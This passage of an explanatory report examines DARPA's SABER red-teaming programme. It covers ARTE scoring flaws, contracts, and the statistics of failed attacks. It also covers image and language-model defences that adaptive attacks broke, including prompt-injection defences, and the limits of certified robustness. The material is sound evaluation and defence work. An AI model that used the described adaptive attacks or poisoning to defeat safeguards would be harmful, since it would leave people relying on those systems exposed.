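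Cost is also hard to define. DARPA told bidders that it would measure computing resources, and that research and development costs would affect the score. Suppose a new printing method costs $500,000 to develop and $2,000 to use. A single attack would cost $502,000, but if the red team used the method ten times and spread the development cost evenly, each attack would cost $52,000. An enemy may spend a different amount, since it could copy the method or already own the printer.

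### Why DARPA combines damage, time and cost

Time and cost matter to a military red team because an attack that takes three weeks to prepare is useless against a vehicle due to pass tomorrow, and a militia may not be able to afford an expensive one. DARPA says that ARTE should lead to a range of workable attacks instead of a single winner, and that the weights can change to suit the setting.

Take three more invented attacks on the ground vehicle. The score columns use different weights for damage, time and cost, in that order:

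| Attack | P | T | C | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed panel | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.17 | 2.94 |
| Sensor interference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.38 |
| Poisoned training data | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.38 | 1.79 |

The poisoned data ranks first under the first set of weights, which counts damage most. Giving more weight to time reverses the order. Both rankings are useful, because an enemy with months to prepare will choose differently from one with a day. But testers who choose the weights after seeing the results can make almost any of these attacks rank first, so DARPA should set the weights beforehand.

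A weighted score can also overlook a useful compromise. Suppose three attacks cost the same and have P and T values of 0.2 and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.9 and 0.2. The middle attack never gets the best score, whatever weights the testers choose, but it would be the most damaging option for an enemy who had no more than 0.7 of the maximum time. The testers should therefore keep the full list of attacks with all three values for each.

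### Why P needs to be reported separately

ARTE can rank a harmless attack above a damaging one. These two examples use the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and instant, but has no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Halves the vehicle's speed, but takes the maximum time and money | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 |

In general, an attack scores higher than doing nothing only if:

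```
wP × (1 − P)  >  wT × T + wC × C
```

In this comparison, the slow, costly attack scores 0.3 for halving the vehicle's speed, while the harmless attack scores 0.4 by earning the maximum for time and cost. A commander short of time and money might accept that ranking, but it is a bad guide to whether the vehicle is fit to field, because the harmless attack reveals no weakness and the other reveals a serious one. DARPA could avoid this by scoring only attacks that do a minimum amount of damage. Even then, an official who saw only the final score couldn't tell whether a gain of 40 per cent came from slowing the vehicle more or from using a cheaper printer.

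The testers have to calculate P from attacked and normal runs in the same conditions, which matters because the ground experiments will use increasingly difficult terrain. Suppose the vehicle averages 6 metres per second on the original course, and on a harder one it averages 4 without an attack and 3 with one. The correct P is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75. Using the 6 from the original course would give 0.5 and credit the red team with a slowdown caused partly by the terrain.

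The testers also need a rule for runs that the vehicle doesn't finish. If a vehicle drives at its usual 5 metres per second for 600 metres and then falls into a ditch, its average speed while moving is normal, so P is 1. If the testers instead divide the 600 metres by the 400 seconds allowed for the run, the average is 1.5 metres per second and P is 0.3. An attack might even make the vehicle drive faster over dangerous ground, which would raise P above 1. The testers should therefore report speed together with the share of runs that reached the goal and the number of crashes.

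ARTE also has no separate term for stealth or for the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle, although DARPA says it will examine both.

### What a rising score would show

DARPA wants to test the hypothesis that a red team with the latest tools can assess AI-enabled systems more effectively than a team without those tools. For its planned targets, DARPA will compare the same red team's performance at different times. By month 9, the team's members will have better tools, but they will also have spent three earlier weeks with the same kind of vehicle.

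The team could separate these causes by repeating some of the original attacks with the original tools in month 9. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline score was 2.0 and that in month 9 the team scores 2.8 with the new tools and 2.4 with the old ones. The total gain is 40 per cent, but half of it would have happened without the new tools, perhaps because the team had learned how the vehicle behaves. A second red team that had never seen the vehicle would give a cleaner comparison but would cost more.

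### Where the slides contradict the solicitation

DARPA presented the programme to bidders on 12 March 2025, the day it published the solicitation. The slides, like the solicitation, define P as N divided by B, where N is performance under attack and B is normal performance. But for the drone, the slides give N as the mission failure rate and B as the mission success rate.

Suppose the drone normally completes 90 per cent of its missions, and a strong attack reduces this to 30 per cent. Under the solicitation's definition, P is 30 divided by 90, or 0.33. Under the slides' definition for the drone, it is the 70 per cent failure rate divided by 90, or 0.78. The following scores use the same weights as before, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3:

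| Attack on the drone | P in the solicitation | ARTE | P on the slides | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 30% | 0.33 | 2.94 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| No effect | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.11 | 4.84 |

The slides' version gives the useless attack a far higher score than the strong one. It can also produce a P above 1, although the solicitation defines P as a ratio between 0 and 1. The slides are probably wrong, and under the solicitation's terms its own text takes precedence over attachments and websites. Readers of a future drone score should still check which definition the testers used.

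The slides also call 1/R "a proxy measure for operational security risk", where R is the ARTE score. This claim does not appear in the solicitation, and 1/R seems to move in the opposite direction to risk. As attacks become faster, cheaper and more damaging, R rises and 1/R falls. An attack that takes the maximum time and money and has no effect would have an R of 1 and therefore the highest 1/R on the scale.

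R would move in the same direction as risk, but it isn't a measure of risk either, because it leaves out how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack and how much harm would follow. Two drones could lose the same share of their missions, but losing a mission to look for civilians near a target would probably do more harm than losing one to film an empty road.

### The contracts and the timetable

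DARPA received 51 bids and has made at least four awards:

| Contractor | Public details of the award |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4.7 million, 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 |
| Kitware | $4 million over two years, announced on 4 May 2026 |
| BAE Systems | Up to $3.9 million, 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028 |
| Concurrent Technologies Corporation | $579,600 committed so far, from 20 January 2026 |

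The Lockheed Martin entry comes from HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), which reproduces federal contract data, and the BAE Systems entry comes from HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026). The Concurrent Technologies award appears in Federal Compass' *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Awarded Contracts*. Concurrent Technologies is the company building a tool with West Point to test for model copying and data leaks.

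The first three awards are worth about $12.6 million in total. HigherGov estimates that Lockheed Martin's contract pays for about 11 full-time staff and BAE Systems' for about nine. DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE Systems' costs instead of fixing a price because, according to the award notice, there is little or no historical data for estimating how much work is needed.

Public records don't show which company is building the toolkit. Kitware says it leads the development of physical-world attacks and will take part in field tests, which suggests it is one of the companies supplying individual techniques. Its partner, Scientific Systems Company, contributes experience with autonomous systems.

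DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the contracts came about three months later. The dates below are inferences, because DARPA hasn't published the actual schedule. They assume that February 2026 was month 1 and that the March 2025 plan still applies:

| Programme month | Event | Inferred date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ground vehicle baseline | June 2026 |
| 7 | Second ground experiment | August 2026 |
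| 10 | Third ground experiment | November 2026 |
| 13 | Fourth ground experiment | February 2027 |
| 14, 16, 19 and 22 | Drone experiments | March, May, August and November 2027 |
| 23 and 24 | Writing up | December 2027 and January 2028 |

This timetable ends when the Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems contracts do, which makes it more plausible. If it is right, the red team has already completed two ground experiments and will hold the third next month. However, a delay in preparing the vehicle or the test site would push back all the later dates.

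As of early October 2026, DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from any experiment. DARPA says the programme targets systems that could enter service within one to three years, so some may be in use before the drone exercise ends.

### Who will see the results

The public may learn little about the exercises. DARPA reviews what contractors want to publish because it expects the research to reveal how military systems perform. Foreign organisations can't take part, and only eligible organisations can get the guide that explains which facts are secret. When one bidder asked DARPA to expand on how the drone would counter electronic warfare, it declined.

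The secrecy makes sense because an enemy could copy a published attack before the vehicle's owners repair the fault. The government team is to write up its tactics and lessons for other military organisations, so restricted results can still reach the people who need them.

The drawback is that independent researchers can't check the scores. A contractor could ask permission to describe a successful new technique and never mention five that failed, which would make the vehicles look weaker than they are. DARPA could also make them look stronger than they are by withholding approval for the most damaging results. DARPA could reduce both problems by publishing the number of attempts, the access level and the range of P for each kind of attack, without naming the vehicle or explaining the method.

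DARPA also bars the red team from using techniques classified above SECRET, so SABER can't show how the vehicles would cope with the most closely guarded American methods, or with similar ones developed by an enemy.

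## What a test result can and cannot prove

If a red team hides a truck from a drone, it has found a weakness in the drone's detector, at least under the conditions of that flight. If the team tries all week and fails, the detector may be secure, or the team may not have found the attack that works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry, because one working attack is enough to break a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

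A single missed truck does not prove that an attack works. A detector that finds 96 of every 100 trucks misses four without any attack, so the red team has to repeat the attack and compare the results with those for unaltered trucks. A confirmed success proves that the weakness exists, however many other attacks fail. It may still not matter to the mission. For example, printed stop signs fooled detectors but never made the simulated car run the sign.

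### What zero successes can show

As with repeated attempts on a language model, if an attack works with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers can turn this round to find the largest p that would still produce n straight failures 5 per cent of the time:

```
upper bound on p, at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Runs, all failures | The true success rate could still be as high as |
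|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3 divided by n gives nearly the same answer. A drone that makes four passes an hour would need about 75 hours of flying to reach the 1 per cent bound, so few field tests will be long enough.

Language models are easier to test in bulk, but a test set can still be too small to catch rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. That model would answer a widely used set of 313 test prompts without a single harmful answer 73.1 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and the largest set in the review had 2,100.

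The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often false outdoors. If a team flies 10 passes on each of three days, and the attack's success depends entirely on the day's light, the team has three independent observations instead of 30, and the upper bound is 63 per cent. Attempts are also not independent when the red team revises an attack as it goes. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts a multi-step adaptive attack as one trial, so a tester who rewords a prompt 20 times and then gives up has recorded one failure.

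More fundamentally, the bound applies only to attacks and conditions like those in the test. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, of which 99 never work and one always does. A tester who picks an attack at random for each of 30 runs has a 74 per cent chance of missing the one that works. The tester would then report a success rate of at most 9.5 per cent, which is correct, since the true rate for a randomly chosen attack is 1 per cent. But an enemy who knows which attack works will succeed every time. More runs help with random faults because each run samples the same source of faults, but an enemy doesn't choose attacks at random.

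For the same reason, success rates from different tests are hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions the common practice of using these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, and draws a parallel with clinical trials. If one supplier's model resists 30 old attacks and another's fails against 12 of 30 new ones, the attacks may account for the whole difference.

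### Defences that failed when the attackers adapted

The best evidence of how much a failed attack proves about a system's security comes from research on defences. Developers publish a defence with their own test results, and other researchers then try to break it with adaptive attacks.

Athalye and his colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*. Most attacks on images follow the slopes of the loss, and these defences made the slopes useless. Some added a step that has no slope, such as rounding, and others added randomness or a very long chain of calculations. Damaging inputs still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. The researchers replaced the missing slopes with approximations and averaged over the randomness. They broke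 six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and accuracy under attack fell to zero for four of them. Adversarial training as Mądry's group did it, one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, kept an accuracy of 47 per cent under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs of this problem that a reader can look for in a test report. A result is suspicious if a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if an attack that may change the image without limit doesn't reach 100 per cent success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't rule the problem out.

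In 2017 almost no developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 of the newer defences and still got past all of them. One defence was a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes its loss change abruptly. Its developers had reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 per cent by averaging the slopes of the loss over 20,000 slightly different versions of the image at each step.

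They did this with well-known methods that were already available to the developers. The developers had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without working out how to beat their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly disputes this. Its tool adapts itself to each defence. In a test on 24 defences, it found 3.0 to 50.8 per cent more damaging inputs for 10 of the models than the standard automated tool did. Anyone who had tested those 10 models with only the older tool would have thought them more robust than they were.

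The same has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study, by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested.

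*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that use the web. In its tests, adaptive attacks compromised two kinds of agent about 92 per cent of the time on average, across a range of defences. The attacks' success rate rose most for the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks.

These are some of the individual results:

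| Defence | Measure | Before adaptation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that keeps only the strongest signals | Accuracy under attack | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Check on whether noise changes the model's answer | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | Attack success | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks | Attack success | 2% | 96% |
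| SnapGuard, on one kind of web agent | Attack success | 15.9% | 80.6% |

Some defences have done better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) presents a defence against which the strongest of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time on one model and 5 per cent on another. However, the defence's own developers ran these tests, and all six attacks were black-box. Many defences that later failed also looked good at this stage. Another promising approach is to check an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker knows those rules, but says it isn't yet known whether such defences would survive a strong attack of this kind.

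An enemy could not necessarily do the same to every fielded system. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the image researchers had the weights. The National Academies found that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the ordinary protections on deployed Air Force systems, but also that defences built for known attacks don't work against new ones. The history mainly shows that a developer's failure to break its own defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues say that such tests can never prove robustness, and that the most a tester can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

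### Certified robustness

Some researchers have tried to escape this cycle with *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit, even one nobody has thought to try, can alter a model's answer to a particular input.

The method that has worked best on large models is *randomised smoothing*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how strong its guarantee is. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes the original image slightly also shifts this cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the copies in the new cloud could just as well have come from the old one, so the vote can't swing far. The answer is safe against any change smaller than R:

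```
R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )
```

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5, pA at 0.9 and pB at 0.1:

```
R = 0.25 × ( 1.28 − (−1.28) ) = 0.64
```

R limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly, each value moves by 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.0017. That is 0.42 of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, too small to see or to store in an ordinary image file.

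The attacker can also concentrate the change, for example by altering 100 values by 16 steps each. But a printed sheet far exceeds the limit. One that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3 produces a total change of 10.4, or 16 times R.

A larger limit costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and chose the best noise level for each limit:

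| Size of change | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The developer has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts that chance at below 0.1 per cent in typical use, but says that certifying one image requires running the model thousands or tens of thousands of times. A drone that certified 30 frames a second with 10,000 copies of each would have to run the model 300,000 times a second. *LipNeXt* develops an alternative that limits how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes, so its certificates are certain rather than highly probable.

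Testers could certify stored photographs overnight, but each standard certificate covers only one input, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains. If testers certify 490 of 1,000 photographs from the range, they can estimate how often similar photographs could be certified, but they have no guarantee for a new picture the drone takes.

#### Attacks outside the guarantee

Smoothing's certificate doesn't cover most of the attacks that SABER's red team might use, such as large patches, jamming, or an intruder swapping the model. It also doesn't show that the training data was clean. A poisoned model could confidently call every truck with a yellow square a shed, and the certificate would then guarantee that small changes don't alter the wrong answer. An attacker can also cause the system to certify a wrong answer. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer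 vision* (2021) mentions the "Shadow Attack", which does this with natural-looking changes that are larger than the limit.

Some certificates cover other kinds of change. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that existing methods can handle geometric changes to an image, but that certificates can't capture every possible change. It leaves changes to text for future work. Certificates for patches are closer to what a drone needs. They guarantee an image classifier's answer whatever an attacker does inside one region of limited size, and the National Academies point to progress in reducing the loss of accuracy and speed that comes with them. Certifying a detector that finds many objects in a whole scene is harder.

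*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability. It adds that smoothing can typically certify robustness only against changes too small for a person to notice.

Certificates are still useful alongside attacks. For the same model, images and size limit, the two results bracket the truth, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate:

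```
certified accuracy  ≤  true worst-case accuracy  ≤  accuracy under the best attack found
```

If a model has 49 per cent certified accuracy and the red team's attack lowers its measured accuracy to 58 per cent (an invented figure), its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. An attack alone gives only the upper figure. The range would narrow if a better attack lowered that figure or a better proof raised the lower one.

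### From the test range to the battlefield

Both kinds of result come from particular scenes. According to the National Academies, a model can lose accuracy when the landscape changes, dirt builds up on a sensor, or someone updates the sensor's software. A model trained without data from freezing weather will do badly in it, and models can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The scene also affects whether an attack works, so a pattern that fails on dry grass may work on snow.

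The best remedy is to vary the conditions and report the result for each one separately. If a roof pattern hides the truck on 10 per cent of passes in sun and 40 per cent under cloud, a test with 80 per cent sunny passes would give an average of 16 per cent. In a region where 80 per cent of days are cloudy, the average would be 34 per cent. A reader with the separate figures can work out the regional average, and can also see that an enemy who can wait for cloud should expect the pattern to hide the truck on 40 per cent of passes.

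The red team should choose test conditions based on where the system will be used. Smith and colleagues recommend that assessors compare the training and evaluation data with data sampled from that environment. If a drone will operate somewhere muddy and its training set has no photographs of mud, the red team should test it in mud.

Red-teaming also can't show how often a weakness will matter in normal service. Writing about civilian AI in *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish red-teaming, which finds failures, from field testing, which shows how widespread those failures are in regular use. A military could use a new detector on low-risk reconnaissance first and check a sample of its answers by other means.

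#### Stand-ins for the real system

Testers sometimes can't use the real drone, so they attack a simulator, an older prototype, or the same software on an office computer. Smith and colleagues accept such proxies when necessary, but want them to be as close to the deployed system as possible. Even a small difference, such as in how the proxy rescales images, can change the result.

Testers can check a stand-in by running perhaps 20 of the same attacks on it and on the system it represents. If the results agree on 19, the stand-in is probably good enough for exploring more attacks of the same kind. If they agree on 11, it predicts the other system's results little better than a coin toss. In either case, the test report should list the known differences between the two systems.

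A red team without access to the model's weights may have to design its attacks on a substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues found this a weak way to test a defence. Networks with the same design can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random numbers, and the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If a developer claims 40 per cent accuracy under attack, a transferred attack that only lowers accuracy to 60 per cent hasn't tested the claim. It may still fairly imitate an enemy who has no better access. The test report should therefore say whether the test was meant to find the worst case or to imitate a particular enemy.

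#### Changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version the red team attacked. Some systems retrain continually as data arrives. Smith and colleagues give the example of a vehicle recogniser that must learn new vehicle models. If a detector has been retrained since last month, thirty failed attacks on the old version put no firm limit on how often attacks would succeed against the current one.

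The owners can agree before fielding on the changes that will require a new test:

- new weights, training data or data suppliers
- a new camera or new sensor software
- a different confidence threshold, or different tracking software
- a new region, season or flying height
- a newly published attack on a similar model
- a failure in service that nobody can explain

The new test needn't repeat everything. Running the library of old attacks on each update shows whether the update has reopened a known weakness. But if the developers have trained the model on that library, a good score may show only that the model has learned those examples. Nasr and colleagues found this with MetaSecAlign, in the table above. The red team should withhold some attacks from the developers and design a few new ones for each major version.

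Majumdar and colleagues point out that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every problem, so the owners also need to monitor the system in use. The National Academies suggest watching for attacks in near real time so operators can respond. An attack that hides objects is especially hard to detect, because a drone that misses a truck produces the same record as a drone that flew over an empty road. The owners could compare the camera's results with those of a second sensor, or send another aircraft over a random sample of the roads the drone reported as empty.

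### The skill and time of the red team

A good team's failure to break a system is better evidence than a poor team's failure. Take an official who thinks, before the test, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the detector has a weakness an enemy could use. The red team then finds nothing. The remaining chance depends on how often that team would find such a weakness if there was one:

```
finds it 80% of the time:  0.5 × 0.2 / ( 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 ) = 17%
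finds it 20% of the time:  0.5 × 0.8 / ( 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 ) = 44%
```

The weak team's test has hardly changed the official's mind, and shouldn't have.

Nasr and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on who the attacker is and what they know. On a selection of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in their competition collectively succeeded every time. Against one defence, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge.

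A red team's skill is difficult to measure, but the testers could plant some known faults and count how many the team finds. If it finds eight of ten, its true rate could still be as low as 49 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Even so, this is better than relying on the team's reputation. The team also has to be free to report what it finds. Smith and colleagues want it to be independent of the developers and its members' careers to be protected.

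The simplest remedy is to state how many people worked on the attacks, for how long, with what computing power and how many queries, and what they knew about the defence. Recording when the team found each new weakness also helps. If a team found four in its first week, one in its second and none in the next three, more time might not have revealed many more. If it found the last one on the final afternoon, the test probably ended too soon.

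### What a usable test report states

Smith and colleagues want the final document to record the system's expected performance, its weaknesses, their effect on the application, and possible repairs. For an official deciding whether to field a system, the report also has to make clear how far the evidence reaches. It should give the raw counts, since a combined score such as ARTE can hide which attacks did any damage. This is a short specimen, with invented results:

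| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Truck detector 4.2 (digital fingerprint of the weights recorded), camera software 7.1, with the usual drone and crew |
| Claim under test | The crew will find a truck on an open road from 40 to 60 metres up, although an enemy has put a printed sheet on its roof |
| Access and effort | Attack A: full access to the weights. Attack B: hidden-box. Four people, 15 working days. The last new working pattern appeared on day 13 |
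| Conditions | One site in May, 12 days, half the passes in sun and half under cloud |
| Attack A | Hid the truck from the detector on 18 of 60 passes, or 30% (95% interval 19% to 43%, if the passes were independent). Sun: 4 of 30. Cloud: 14 of 30 |
| Attack B | 0 of 30 passes. The true rate could be as high as 9.5%, on the same assumption |
| Comparison | Ordinary printed sheet: 3 of 60. Bare truck: 1 of 60 |
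| Effect on the mission | The crew also missed the truck on 11 of the 18 passes |
| Not tested | Night, snow, infrared, poisoned training data, jamming, intrusion into the data link |
| Retest | After any change to the weights, camera or threshold, or before use in a new region |
| Conclusion | An enemy who has the weights can hide a truck from the detector on about three passes in ten, and more often under cloud. The team found no working attack without the weights, but the test does not rule one out |

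The entry on effort shows that the team was still finding new patterns two days before it stopped, so 30 per cent is probably not the worst that an enemy with the weights could do. The result for attack A also depends on the weather, so the interval should be wider if the cloudy passes all fell on a few days.

The conclusion reports the two attacks separately because a combined rate would not describe either an enemy who has the weights or one who doesn't. *Cortex* distinguishes between a rate that pools all the attempts and one that averages the rates for each case. Pooling the specimen's results gives 18 successes in 90 passes, or 20 per cent, and averaging the two rates gives 15 per cent.
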